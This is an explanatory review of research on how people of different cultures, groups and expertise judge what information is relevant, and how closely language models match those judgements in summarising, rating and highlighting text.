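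People also differ in how specific they are. *Mapping Written Words to Spoken Words in a Different Language* (2026) found that English speakers naturally named the sport in a picture, such as baseball or golf, whereas Hindi speakers tended to call it a game or describe another part of the picture. The Hindi speakers may have thought the particular sport unimportant or may not have recognised it, but the captions don't show which.

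*A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity Across Languages* (2025) points out that a caption translated from English leaves out things a native speaker of the target language would have mentioned, such as the blue sky in its Japanese example. If developers produce training data by translating English captions, the resulting system could write fluent Japanese and still choose what to mention as an English speaker would.

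### Six groups that gave the same answer

Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, asked about relevance more directly, and in a single language. They analysed 7,458 annotations from 744 Black, Latino and white annotators, with each group divided into people under 36 and people over 37. Each person judged about ten texts from one of three datasets (SST-2, CoS-E or DynaSent, which contains customer reviews) and marked the words that supported their answer.

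People who disagree about the answer will mark different evidence, so the team compared marks only for texts on which all six groups had given the same answer: 209 of 480 in DynaSent, 152 of 263 in SST-2 and 161 of 500 in CoS-E. The marks still differed. Young Black annotators' marks overlapped least with those of the other groups on the two sentiment datasets, though not on the common-sense questions, and white annotators' marks overlapped most with the others' on average. The comparison leaves out 58 per cent of the texts, presumably including many that the groups understood most differently, so it may understate how much the groups disagree about relevance.

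Some of the difference may come from how much people marked. The table gives the average share of the text that each group highlighted.

| Group | DynaSent | SST-2 | CoS-E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black, over 37 | 33.7% | 32.1% | 31.9% |
| Black, under 36 | 32.5% | 25.1% | 32.9% |
| Latino, over 37 | 31.5% | 30.7% | 34.1% |
| Latino, under 36 | 29.8% | 27.8% | 32.2% |
| White, over 37 | 34.7% | 29.1% | 33.3% |
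| White, under 36 | 29.1% | 32.7% | 33.6% |

On SST-2, young Black annotators marked the fewest words on average. Given the two groups' averages, even if young white annotators had marked every word that young Black annotators did, token F1 between the groups would be only 0.87. But on DynaSent, young Black annotators marked slightly more words than average, so marking fewer words can't explain their lower overlap there.

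Jakobsen and colleagues also compared each group's marks with the words that mattered most to 16 AI models, using two methods to extract those words. On the sentiment datasets, the models matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except on SST-2, where they matched young white annotators better than older white ones. Overall, the models tended to match older and white annotators best. The models were BERT and similar ones, which are far smaller than current language models and work differently.

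Even for those models, the age pattern may be an artefact of the scoring. The team let each model select the same share of words as the group it was being compared with had marked on average. Suppose a model picks its words at random and a group marks a share *s* of the text. Then

- expected precision = expected recall = *s*, so F1 is about *s*

On SST-2, a model choosing at random would score about 0.33 against young white annotators and 0.25 against young Black annotators. With one of the two extraction methods, the 16 models averaged 0.29, roughly what chance would produce. The average gap between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054, smaller than the 0.076 gap that chance would produce on SST-2.

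The details also fit this explanation. On the sentiment datasets, older annotators marked more than younger ones of the same ethnicity in five of the six comparisons. The exception, white annotators on SST-2, was also the exception in the model results. Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that age differences in grammar were responsible, which remains possible. The percentages in the table also cover all the texts, including those the team left out of its comparison. A measure corrected for chance, such as kappa, would help settle the question. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with current language models.

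### Why group differences predict individuals poorly

Only one person from each group marked each text in Jakobsen's study, so it is impossible to check whether two young Black annotators would have agreed with each other more than with a white annotator over 37. Each group's result on SST-2 also depends on just 26 people. The team estimated uncertainty by repeatedly changing which groups it paired together, which doesn't measure how much the results would change with different annotators.

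The groups were also more clearly separated than they are in real life, because the team replaced anyone whose answers in its own survey didn't match the group they were recruited for. Many people recruited as Latino, for example, described themselves as white. The team noted that such answers aren't necessarily errors, since people can identify with more than one ethnicity.

In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three datasets in which several people from each group judged whether the same text was offensive, which allowed comparison within groups. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2 per cent of the variation in how people labelled the same text. Pairs of annotators agreed 63 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset, and whether they came from the same group made a difference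 of at most 3.1 percentage points. These figures are for offensiveness and could be different for relevance.

Wang and colleagues describe each judgement as a sum:

- individual judgement = shared baseline + deviation typical of the person's group + individual remainder

When researchers average over *n* people from a group, the variance around the group's typical deviation shrinks to 1/*n* of its original size, but the typical deviation itself stays the same. A difference between groups can therefore be obvious in averages even when it is almost invisible in individuals.

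The finding that demographics explain little about individuals is compatible with sizeable differences between group averages. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other would mark the note about the soup pan. Two people from the same group would then agree 52 per cent of the time, and two people from different groups 48 per cent of the time. Group membership would explain only 4 per cent of the variation in answers, but the gap of 20 percentage points would be easy to detect with a few hundred people in each group.

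Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they prompted language models to predict people's judgements. Telling the models about each person's background left their accuracy for individuals almost unchanged, at about 0.59. But it raised the correlation between the models' average prediction for each text and people's average judgement from 0.43 to as much as 0.54. An AI assistant that guessed what matters to a user from their age and ethnicity would often be wrong, and it could ask them instead. But a developer who recruits annotators from only one group may get a biased picture of what people in general consider relevant.

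### Good average scores and poor overlap with one group

An average gives most weight to the largest group. Suppose 90 of 100 annotators belong to one group and 10 to another, and a model's F1 is 0.80 with each member of the larger group but only 0.30 with each member of the smaller:

- overall F1 = 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.75

If the model's overlap with the smaller group fell to zero, the overall score would still be 0.72.

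Scoring a model against a majority vote can completely hide cultural differences in what people find relevant. Suppose a host asks ten people to mark whatever guests should know about the menu. All ten mark the dishes that contain meat, and one, who avoids alcohol for religious reasons, also marks the wine in a sauce. The majority vote leaves out the wine, so a model that marks only the meat dishes gets a perfect score, while one that also marks the wine loses points for including something irrelevant.

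Checking that a model gives each group's preferred answers may not reveal this either. Jakobsen and colleagues found that how well a model matched a group's answers was unrelated to how well it matched the group's marks. This is weak evidence, because the models' overlap with people's marks was so close to chance. Still, a model could match a group's answers but not its marks, for example by giving everyone's answer that the dinner is unsuitable for a guest while missing the ingredient that one group cares about.

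A developer can show such gaps by reporting the score for each group, especially the lowest. If a group has only a few annotators, though, a low score may reflect one person's habits. The developer also has to choose groups that differ in ways that matter for the task. Grouping the guests by age and ethnicity, for example, wouldn't identify those who avoid alcohol or are allergic to chicken.

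## How expertise changes what people find relevant

When laypeople disagree about what is relevant, a developer could ask an expert and treat the answer as the standard. This would work for some questions about Mary's menu. An allergist could say, for example, whether traces of chicken from the soup pan would hurt her. Developers already use experts in a similar way. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a process in which senior experts write standards for judging AI answers. Other experts, such as tenured scholars or journalists who have covered one subject for decades, then apply the standards to a sample of answers. Their labels become the reference for AI systems that judge many more answers.

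Experts make a good standard only if they pick out better considerations than other people do and more or less agree on them.

### How physicists and students sort problems

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight experts and eight novices to group 24 mechanics problems by how similar the solutions would be, without using pencil and paper. They counted advanced PhD students in physics as experts, and the novices were undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics.

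The undergraduates and the PhD students both made between eight and nine piles on average, and made nearly the same piles when they sorted the cards again. But the undergraduates grouped problems that involved the same objects, such as blocks on inclined planes, while the PhD students grouped problems that could be solved with the same law, such as the conservation of energy, even if the problems looked nothing alike. Of the 20 kinds of pile that more than one person in a group made, only five appeared in both groups. The PhD students took about 45 seconds per problem, compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

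For a second study, the team wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. One undergraduate made a pile labelled "Always a block of some mass hanging down". He also put two problems under conservation of energy because their stories mentioned energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum. A physics professor's piles differed from the team's classification on only one problem. Two problems differed only in the question asked but required different laws, so the question alone determined which facts mattered.

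In a separate test, eight novices and eight graduate students circled the words that helped them decide how difficult each problem was. The two groups mostly chose the same words, though the graduate students circled fewer, almost always a subset of those the novices circled. If a novice circles ten words and a graduate student circles six of them, token F1 is 0.75, and a researcher who had only the marks might conclude that the novice was a little more thorough.

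The experts differed from the novices in what they inferred from the words. When two physicists explained how they would approach the 20 problems, they cited features such as "no external forces" or a "before and after situation", which the problems rarely stated. A physicist could infer "no external forces" from a phrase like "neglecting friction". Two novices cited friction, gravity and other things named in the text. People can only highlight what is in the text, so measuring how much their highlights overlap misses part of what expertise adds.

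These studies are small, and the division may be less sharp than they suggest. Mason and Singh gave a similar sorting task to three introductory classes and report findings that contrast with those of Chi's team in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*. The task also favoured the experts' way of sorting, because participants had to group problems by their solutions. Grouping all the inclined planes together would make sense for another purpose, such as choosing pictures for a textbook.

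### When experts can be trusted to ignore what is irrelevant

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau argued that experts stand out more by which information they use than by how much. The graduate students who circled fewer words fit this view. But experience doesn't always teach people what to ignore. Gaeth and Shanteau (1984), in *Reducing the influence of irrelevant information on experienced decision makers*, tested 12 students who were experienced at judging soil, and found that irrelevant information influenced their judgements. A lecture about the problem barely helped. Interactive training afterwards reduced the influence and made the judgements more accurate, and it still seemed to have an effect on the five judges whom the researchers tested again more than a year later. (All the judges had the lecture first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.)

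Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about how good experts are because they had studied different kinds of expert. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at fields that deal with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while those who studied thinking had looked at fields such as physics, where the subject matter stays the same. According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have agreed since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists but develops only under certain conditions.

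Agreement between experts varies by field too. By the count of Chi and colleagues, their two physicists differed on the basic approach to only three of the 20 problems, and those differences came from one of them treating "work" as a separate category from the conservation of energy. The two human-rights lawyers who marked relevant facts in court cases had a mean kappa of only 0.24. *MATCH* (2026), which describes a system for tagging research articles with concepts, falls somewhere in between. Two experts in each scientific field judged whether the concepts were relevant to the articles, and they agreed 76 per cent of the time. The paper also gives a version of kappa that assumes chance agreement of one half:

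- adjusted kappa = (0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.52

This would count as "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale. The system scored higher in fields where the two experts agreed more, and the paper suggests that some of the system's apparent errors in the other fields reflect disagreement about relevance. If a developer had asked only one expert per field, all of these would have looked like system errors.

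An expert's judgement can also become less authoritative just outside their speciality. In a small experiment for *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reconsidered 151 disagreements with an AI model about the relevance of parts of a report, and could see the model's reasoning where it was available. Experts whose knowledge matched the question less closely were more likely to adopt the model's answer. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the test seems to have treated the 151 disagreements as independent although they came from only 20 reports. Changing one's mind after learning more is reasonable. But if developers use experts as the standard for an AI system, and those experts defer to one when unsure, high agreement is weaker evidence that the system is right.

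### The person who asked and the person who knows the subject

In document search, the preferred judge of relevance is usually the person who asked the question. *Mix and Match* (2018) explains that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which evaluates search engines, typically has the same person write a search topic and judge the documents for it. That person knows best what they are looking for, and a written description never conveys all of it.

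Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, tested whether other people could take over this job. They compared three kinds of judge:

- Gold judges had written the search topics and were experts in the task.
- Silver judges were experts in the task but had not written the topics.
- Bronze judges were neither.

Agreement between the three groups was low. Replacing one group with another made small but consistent differences to how search engines scored and ranked. The team concluded that bronze judges may be able to stand in for the others, with some caution, but that gold judges are preferable. (*Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) also found low agreement between judges but stable rankings.)

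Gold and silver judges were both experts, so expertise alone doesn't make two people interchangeable as judges of relevance. Gold judges had also written the questions, so they knew what they meant. But the study had no group of people who had written the question without being experts, which is the position of most people who consult a doctor or an AI assistant. It can't show whose judgement to prefer when the person asking disagrees with an expert, for example when Mary knows how much she would mind being ill tomorrow but an allergist knows how likely that is.

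Demeester, Aly and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement*, suggest a more modest use for other people's judgements. They treat an assessor's rating as a prediction of what users would find relevant, and don't assume that it is the truth. For each level i on the rating scale, they estimate

- p(R | i) = the probability that a random user would find an item relevant, given that an assessor rated it i

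If this probability is 0.7 for the top level, a document with a top rating counts as 0.7 of a relevant document. A developer could use expert ratings in the same way, as evidence about what other people need. But researchers rarely observe the users, so they estimate the probabilities from how often assessors disagree with one another. The team acknowledges that this works only if assessors can put themselves in the user's position. If experts all overlooked the same concern of ordinary users, they would agree with one another, and the estimate would be too high.

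### A gorilla in a lung scan

In 2013 the psychologists Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, in five sets of chest scans. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last set. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital, where Wolfe worked, most of those who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it. Wolfe said they missed it because they were looking for cancer nodules.

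Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on something else. It affects non-experts too. All 25 people without medical training who did the same task missed the gorilla, while 4 of the 24 radiologists noticed it. That difference is just about large enough to suggest that radiologists notice more, but in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of 14 papers, Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) consider it too small to be clear evidence either way.

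Training changes what attracts an expert's attention. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, radiologists and untrained people briefly saw a chest X-ray before an unrelated visual task. A nodule on one side of the X-ray drew the radiologists' attention to that side, but not the untrained people's.

### Whether the gorilla was irrelevant

One could reply that the radiologists made no mistake about relevance. They were asked to find nodules, and the gorilla was neither a nodule nor anything else that occurs in a lung, so ignoring it could even be a sign of skill.

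A study of fingerprint analysts supports this reply. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, asked 40 professionals and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of prints matched. In the last pair, half of each group saw a small gorilla at the edge of a print, and the other half saw a large one that spanned nearly the whole print and looked like ridges thickened by pressure. Only two of 20 analysts noticed the large gorilla, compared with nine of 20 novices. The analysts were also much better at the job. They judged 93 per cent of pairs correctly, against 69 per cent, and never matched prints from different sources. Pressure varies every time a finger touches a surface, so analysts learn to disregard it. Robson and Tangen therefore see the misses as most likely an expression of expertise. (The difference was not significant if they counted only people who mentioned the gorilla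 before any follow-up question.)

The reply is less convincing when experts miss a tumour. In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) asked 50 radiologists, about half of them still in training, to mark every lung nodule of at least 3 millimetres in a series of chest scans. The last scan came from a real patient and also showed a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across and swollen lymph nodes. Afterwards, the researchers asked directly whether that scan had shown signs of either. Fifteen of the 50 had missed the swollen nodes and 33 had missed the mass, so a majority vote would have left out the breast cancer.

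Another 30 radiologists then saw the same scan and a normal one, with a list of possible findings to tick. One missed the mass, three missed the swollen nodes, and nobody reported either on the normal scan. So the mass was easy to see, and radiologists recognized it when they considered the possibility. But the list named "a breast mass", so this test doesn't show how many would have found it if asked simply to report anything unusual.

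More experienced radiologists did no better. The data on years of experience were about 3.4 times as likely if experience made no difference as if it did, just above the team's chosen cut-off of 3 for moderate evidence. The evidence was too weak to tell whether the number of chest scans a radiologist read per week made a difference. All the participants were radiologists, so the study compares experts with different levels of experience rather than experts with laypeople. It also used a single scan in a setting where no patient depended on the answer.

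The table lists the gorilla studies with three others that Hults and colleagues describe. In the first, participants watched a video of a simulated operation and had to report abnormalities. In the second, participants watched a simulated cardiac arrest, and in the third, they carried out a simulated traffic stop.

| Task | Unexpected item | Noticed by experts | Noticed by novices or trainees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
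| Finding lung nodules | Gorilla | 17% | 0% |
| Matching fingerprints | Small gorilla | 30% | 20% |
| Matching fingerprints | Large gorilla | 10% | 45% |
| Watching an operation | Patient's head moves | 42% | 83% |
| Watching an operation | Leaking catheter | 23% | 39% |
| Watching a cardiac arrest | Disconnected oxygen supply | 30% | 20% |
| Stopping a car | Gun on the dashboard | 67% | 42% |

Experts were better at noticing the gun and perhaps the oxygen supply, hazards that their work presumably teaches them to watch for. They did worse when the item resembled something they had learned to disregard, or when it was outside their usual concerns, as the head movement may have been for anaesthesiologists watching for heart and breathing problems. The smaller differences could be due to chance, and Hults and colleagues consider the role of expertise uncertain because most of the studies were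 small. They also doubt that all the misses were inattentional blindness in the strict sense, since some participants may have been watching for other problems, though a miss can harm a patient either way.

### What an expert can settle

These results support using experts as the standard for technical relevance within a defined task. On questions such as which law solves a mechanics problem, whether two fingerprints match or whether a shadow on a scan is a nodule, experts notice things that laypeople don't, and a layperson who disagrees is probably mistaken. A vote among laypeople would be a poor substitute because they can share a misconception, as the undergraduates did when they sorted problems by their objects. But more than one expert should answer, since even specialists in the same field can differ widely.

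Experts have no special authority over whose interests count or how much. Radiologists usually have a duty to report significant findings they weren't looking for, but *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* describes considerable debate about the practice. Many such findings turn out to need no action, and reporting them can cause needless worry and treatment. Failing to report one that proves serious can lead to a malpractice suit. A radiologist can estimate how often a certain kind of shadow turns out to be cancer, but whether a one-in-a-thousand chance justifies a month of anxiety depends on the patient. Fear of a lawsuit also gives the radiologist a reason to mention the shadow, but that reason concerns the radiologist's own interests.

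*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* allows for "reasonable pluralism", in which experts disagree deeply even though neither is confused about the task. A larger group of experts then decides, following the same guidelines. This produces the label an automated judge needs, but it doesn't show that the minority was wrong. If the disagreement is about values, adding experts mainly shows which values are common among them.

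Experts also cannot be relied on to notice hazards outside the task they were set. Williams and colleagues note a recent push for radiologists to concentrate on specific tasks, to reduce how many unimportant findings they report. Their results suggest that this could also lead radiologists to miss more cancers. An AI system trained to reproduce experts' marks on a narrow task would learn to leave out the same things, and would score highly for agreeing with them.

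To catch unexpected items, Hults and colleagues suggest a further review by people with different expectations or goals, who might find those items relevant. Williams and colleagues suggest checklists that direct a clinician's attention to one thing at a time. But a checklist helps only with hazards that somebody thought to include, and the researchers put the breast mass on theirs because they already knew it was there.

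## How closely language models match human judgements of relevance

Researchers can compare a language model with people by asking it what is important, seeing what it keeps when space is short, or having it highlight the evidence for an answer. A model can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another. For example, an AI assistant might name Mary's chicken allergy first when asked what matters about the dinner, but leave the chicken stock out of a one-line description of the menu and highlight only the roast chicken as evidence that she can't eat the meal.

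Salience is how important someone considers a piece of information compared with the rest of the text. A model's stated salience is what it labels important, and its revealed salience is what it keeps when it has to leave something out.

### Measuring salience with shorter and shorter summaries

Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and 11 open models from the Llama, Mistral and OLMo families. The models summarised abstracts of clinical trials, related-work sections of language-processing papers, discussion sections of astrophysics papers, and transcripts of meetings. Each summary had a limit of 10, 20, 50, 100 or 200 words, on the assumption that a model with less room drops the least important information first.

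To track what the models dropped, the team used questions:

1. GPT-4o read summaries of different lengths and wrote questions that most texts of that kind would answer, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?" After merging duplicates, the team had between 10 and 21 questions for each kind of text.
2. A second model answered each question from the full text and split the answer into separate claims.
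3. A third model checked which of those claims each summary supported.

The score for a question is then

- answerability = claims in the full answer that the summary supports / all claims in the full answer

Suppose the question is which dishes contain chicken, and the full menu supports four claims. If a 50-word summary supports two of them and a 10-word summary supports one, answerability falls from 0.50 to 0.25. A question has high salience if even the shortest summaries answer it. For the clinical trials, 10-word summaries usually conveyed the study's focus and the condition it treated, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared in summaries of 100 words or more.

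The measure favours questions with short answers. For the meetings, a full answer averaged 161.5 words, so a 200-word summary had little room for a second one. The measure can also miss omissions that all the models share, because GPT-4o wrote the questions from the models' own summaries.

### What models say and what they keep

Trienes and colleagues asked 18 experts to rate the importance of the questions from 1 to 5. Physicians rated those about clinical trials, and graduate students or faculty rated the rest. The experts agreed more on some kinds of text than on others.

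| Kind of text | Questions | Experts | Mean correlation between experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meetings | 10 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Clinical trials | 21 | 3 | 0.46 |
| Language-processing papers | 14 | 5 | 0.26 |
| Astrophysics papers | 13 | 5 | 0.16 |

The models rated the same questions, so the team could compare each model's stated salience with what it kept in its summaries. The next table shows correlations for three of the models, the average across models, and a random baseline.

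| Comparison | Random | OLMo | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated ratings by the same model | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Repeated summaries by the same model | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Model's ratings and its own summaries | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Model's ratings and experts' ratings | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
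| Model's summaries and experts' ratings | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The correlation between what the models kept and the experts' ratings averaged only 0.24, barely above the random baseline's 0.22. The team calculated these figures from the 200-word summaries because that length matched the experts best. At that length, the models also had to leave out the least, since the clinical abstracts averaged only 290 words.

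The models' consistency from one set of summaries to the next was 0.98, but the random baseline also reached 0.92, probably because each score is an average over about a hundred texts or more, which smooths out most differences. Better evidence of consistency is that a model tended to include the same individual claims each time it summarised a text, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.75 to 0.80.

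The 0.24 comes from comparing models' behaviour with experts' ratings of questions. The experts didn't write summaries, and Trienes and colleagues warn that the ratings may not reflect how people summarise. For example, a host who rates Mary's allergy 5 out of 5 might still leave it out of a ten-word text message about dinner.

Comparing ratings with ratings is fairer, and here the better models look much closer to people. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the experts', while the experts' correlation with one another, averaged over the four kinds of text, was only 0.37. If the team compared GPT-4o with the experts' average rating, the right benchmark is higher, because an average is less erratic than one person. When *k* experts have a mean correlation of *r* with each other, one more expert like them should have a correlation with their average of about

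- r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

This gives 0.73 for the meetings, 0.57 for the trials, 0.41 for the language-processing papers and 0.28 for astrophysics, with an average of 0.50. By either benchmark, GPT-4o's stated priorities were about as close to the experts' as another expert's would have been. These correlations are very rough because they rest on so few questions. The team also reports that the link between models and experts was generally weak, even for the texts on which experts agreed more.

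GPT-4o's summaries matched the experts less than half as well as its ratings did. In one example, all three physicians gave the highest rating to a question about the significant statistical results of a trial. The models rated it 4.0, but the content of their summaries implied a rating of only 2.5 on the same scale. A developer who checks a model by asking it to rate information may therefore not notice that its summaries leave out information it rated as important.

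### Newer models, ordinary readers and novels

More recent models also come close to people's judgements when asked directly what is important. In *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) used 120 web pages on which at least 12 people had highlighted passages for their own purposes. (Both work for Glasp, a highlighting company.) They treated the 15 per cent of sentences with the most highlights as the readers' choice. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 ranked the sentences by importance, and the researchers kept the top fifth.

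Readers highlight early sentences and long sentences more often, so a method that kept only those would appear to share the readers' judgement. The researchers therefore compared each sentence the readers chose with others of similar length and position on the same page. GPT-5.4 kept 38.4 per cent of the chosen sentences and 19.9 per cent of the similar ones. On the 92 pages where the researchers could also score a single reader against the other readers, the gaps between the two rates were as follows.

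| Who selected the sentences | Gap in percentage points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One human reader | 18.2 | 12.3 to 24.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.4 | 12.1 to 24.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.0 | 16.1 to 30.1 |

Nakayashiki and Watanabe conclude that GPT-5.4 predicts the crowd about as well as one of its members and that Claude Opus 5 does better. The first conclusion fits the data, but the intervals for Claude and the human reader overlap too much to establish the second. Matching one reader also doesn't require much understanding. A 1958 formula that picks out sentences by word frequency had a gap of 8.8 points on a slightly larger set of pages.

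The wording of the instruction affected the models, as it had Chiang and Lee's annotators. The gap was 15.8 points when the models were told to rank sentences by importance and 7.4 when they were told to predict what a typical reader would highlight. The models may also have seen some of these highlights during training, because the service publishes them. If both models had memorised the highlights, they should have done better on the pages with older ones, but only GPT-5.4 did.

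These results seem to conflict with the weak correlations Trienes and colleagues found. Nakayashiki and Watanabe do not resolve the conflict, but suggest that readers' highlights may be easier to predict than experts' ratings, and that ranking sentences is a different task from summarising. The GPT-4o figures support the second suggestion, since the model also matched people much better when asked to set priorities than when it wrote summaries.

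Neither study includes summaries written by people. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout, GLM 4 and four versions of Qwen. The researchers matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described. The Wikipedia summaries skipped 22 per cent of chapters. GPT-5.4 skipped 17 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24 per cent, but two of the smallest models skipped 43 and 45 per cent.

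Most of the models put more emphasis on endings than the Wikipedia authors did. The average sentence described a point 54% of the way through the novel in the human summaries and 57% in those by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference is small, but GPT-5.4's summaries had a noticeable spike in sentences about the very end of the books, and the models' bias towards endings was stronger when they had the full text than when they had only the title and author. This method wouldn't detect whether two summaries chose different events from the same chapters. Each novel also had only one human summary, so it isn't known how much two human summaries would have differed.

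### Highlighting the relevant passages

In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) tested whether models mark the same evidence as people. They used Wikipedia articles from INEX, an initiative that evaluated search systems. For 120 search topics, INEX assessors had highlighted "all, and only, relevant text" in the relevant articles, producing just over 10,000 topic-article pairs. The researchers gave each model six worked examples and had it extract the relevant text from each article. They repeated the test with three sets of examples, and measured the overlap between the models' extracts and the assessors' highlights in characters instead of words.

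In a separate test, the models judged whether an article was relevant at all. The irrelevant articles came from three levels of a ranking that combined the results of many search systems. The table gives figures for the most difficult group, from the top hundred. All three models judged a smaller share of the lower-ranked irrelevant articles to be relevant. The ranges in the table cover two years of INEX data and, for the highlights, all three sets of examples.

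| Model | Precision of highlights | Recall of highlights | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46–0.56 | 0.60–0.71 | 90–94% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.53–0.62 | 0.67–0.84 | 61–72% | 20–22% |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | – | 57–64% | 17–19% |

Llama accepted most of the irrelevant articles, and with one set of examples it highlighted more than half the text in 81 per cent of the 2009 articles. A model that highlighted everything would have a recall of 1, so Llama's recall doesn't show that it judged relevance well. The two GPT models were over-cautious and rejected between 28 and 43 per cent of the articles that people had found relevant, but they were better than Llama at distinguishing relevant articles from irrelevant ones. On the 2009 data, GPT-4.1-mini accepted relevant articles 39 percentage points more often than irrelevant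 ones from the top hundred, compared with 20 points for Llama.

Saha and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more conservative, but the order of their models doesn't support a trend. They treat GPT-4o-mini as the most advanced of the three, though OpenAI released it in 2024, before GPT-4.1-mini. The older GPT-3.5 was also cautious. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023), it agreed with human assessors on 90 per cent of the documents they had judged irrelevant, but on only 50 per cent of the relevant ones. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), the reasoning model o3 came close to an additional human annotator on one image-search dataset, but on another it missed about a third of the matches an expert accepted.

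GPT-4.1-mini's best F1, about 0.67, corresponds to an intersection over union of roughly 0.5. This is similar to the estimate for the two people who marked film reviews for ERASER, though they worked with different texts and a different question. Saha and colleagues note that there is little information about how well the INEX assessors agreed with one another, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap between the model and the assessors is due to the model.

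The models were less precise when the relevant text was scattered. With one set of examples, GPT-4.1-mini's precision was 0.62 for articles with a single relevant passage and 0.50 for those with several, while Llama's fell from 0.55 to 0.47. Precision also tended to be lower when only a small part of a long article was relevant. Some of that drop is expected, because a model that highlighted text at random would have a precision equal to the relevant share of the article. But such cases are common in practice, such as a long menu that mentions chicken stock once.

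Saha and colleagues then gave GPT-4o-mini the articles on which the other two models had a precision of 0.2 or less in every attempt. Its average precision was between 0.15 and 0.25, compared with less than 0.1 for the others. The comparison favours GPT-4o-mini because the team had selected articles on which the other two had failed. A more useful result is that examples in which only a small share of the text was relevant raised its precision to 0.34 on the 2009 articles and 0.29 on the 2010 ones.

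Sometimes GPT-4.1-mini highlighted nothing and replied that the article held no relevant information. With one set of examples, this happened for 340 of the 4,858 articles from 2009, or 7 per cent, even though a person had highlighted something in each of them.

When models only label documents, their agreement with people is also modest. In *TRUE*, Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025) report kappas of 0.20 to 0.25 between Llama models and human assessors on a four-level relevance scale, and 0.35 to 0.46 when they merged the levels into two. Even with agreement this low on individual documents, model labels can rank search engines in almost the same order as human labels do.

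### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Language models often agree with one another more than with people. Fröbe and colleagues found this when they compared relevance assessors, using models that included GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Llama 3.1, as cited by Mohtadi and Demartini in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026). *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports the same pattern among models that scored essays, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that the moral grounds leading models chose for their judgements were also more like one another's than like people's.

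The highlighting data show a similar gap with newer models. The sentences that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 kept had an average intersection over union of 0.455, against 0.121 for random selections of the same size. Nakayashiki and Watanabe's figures imply only about 0.19 between GPT-5.4's sentences and the readers' choice. (The readers' choice was a smaller set, but complete overlap would still have given about 0.7.)

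If models made mistakes independently, agreement between them would be good evidence that they were right. Suppose two models each misjudge 20 per cent of the lines on a menu. With independent mistakes,

- they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of lines
- they are both wrong on 0.2² = 4 per cent
- when they agree, they are wrong 4 / 68 = 6 per cent of the time

If the two models instead make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every line and are both wrong on 20 per cent of them. Agreement is higher, but the second model adds no information.

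Models are likely to share mistakes because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that summaries by different families of models had a similar style, and suggests that shared architectures or training are the cause. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters to an LLM?*, found that models assign importance in similar ways when they summarise, and very differently from older methods. They also found that models from the same family resembled each other more than models of the same size did. Trienes and colleagues found no consistent effect of family, so using models from different companies may not make their mistakes independent.

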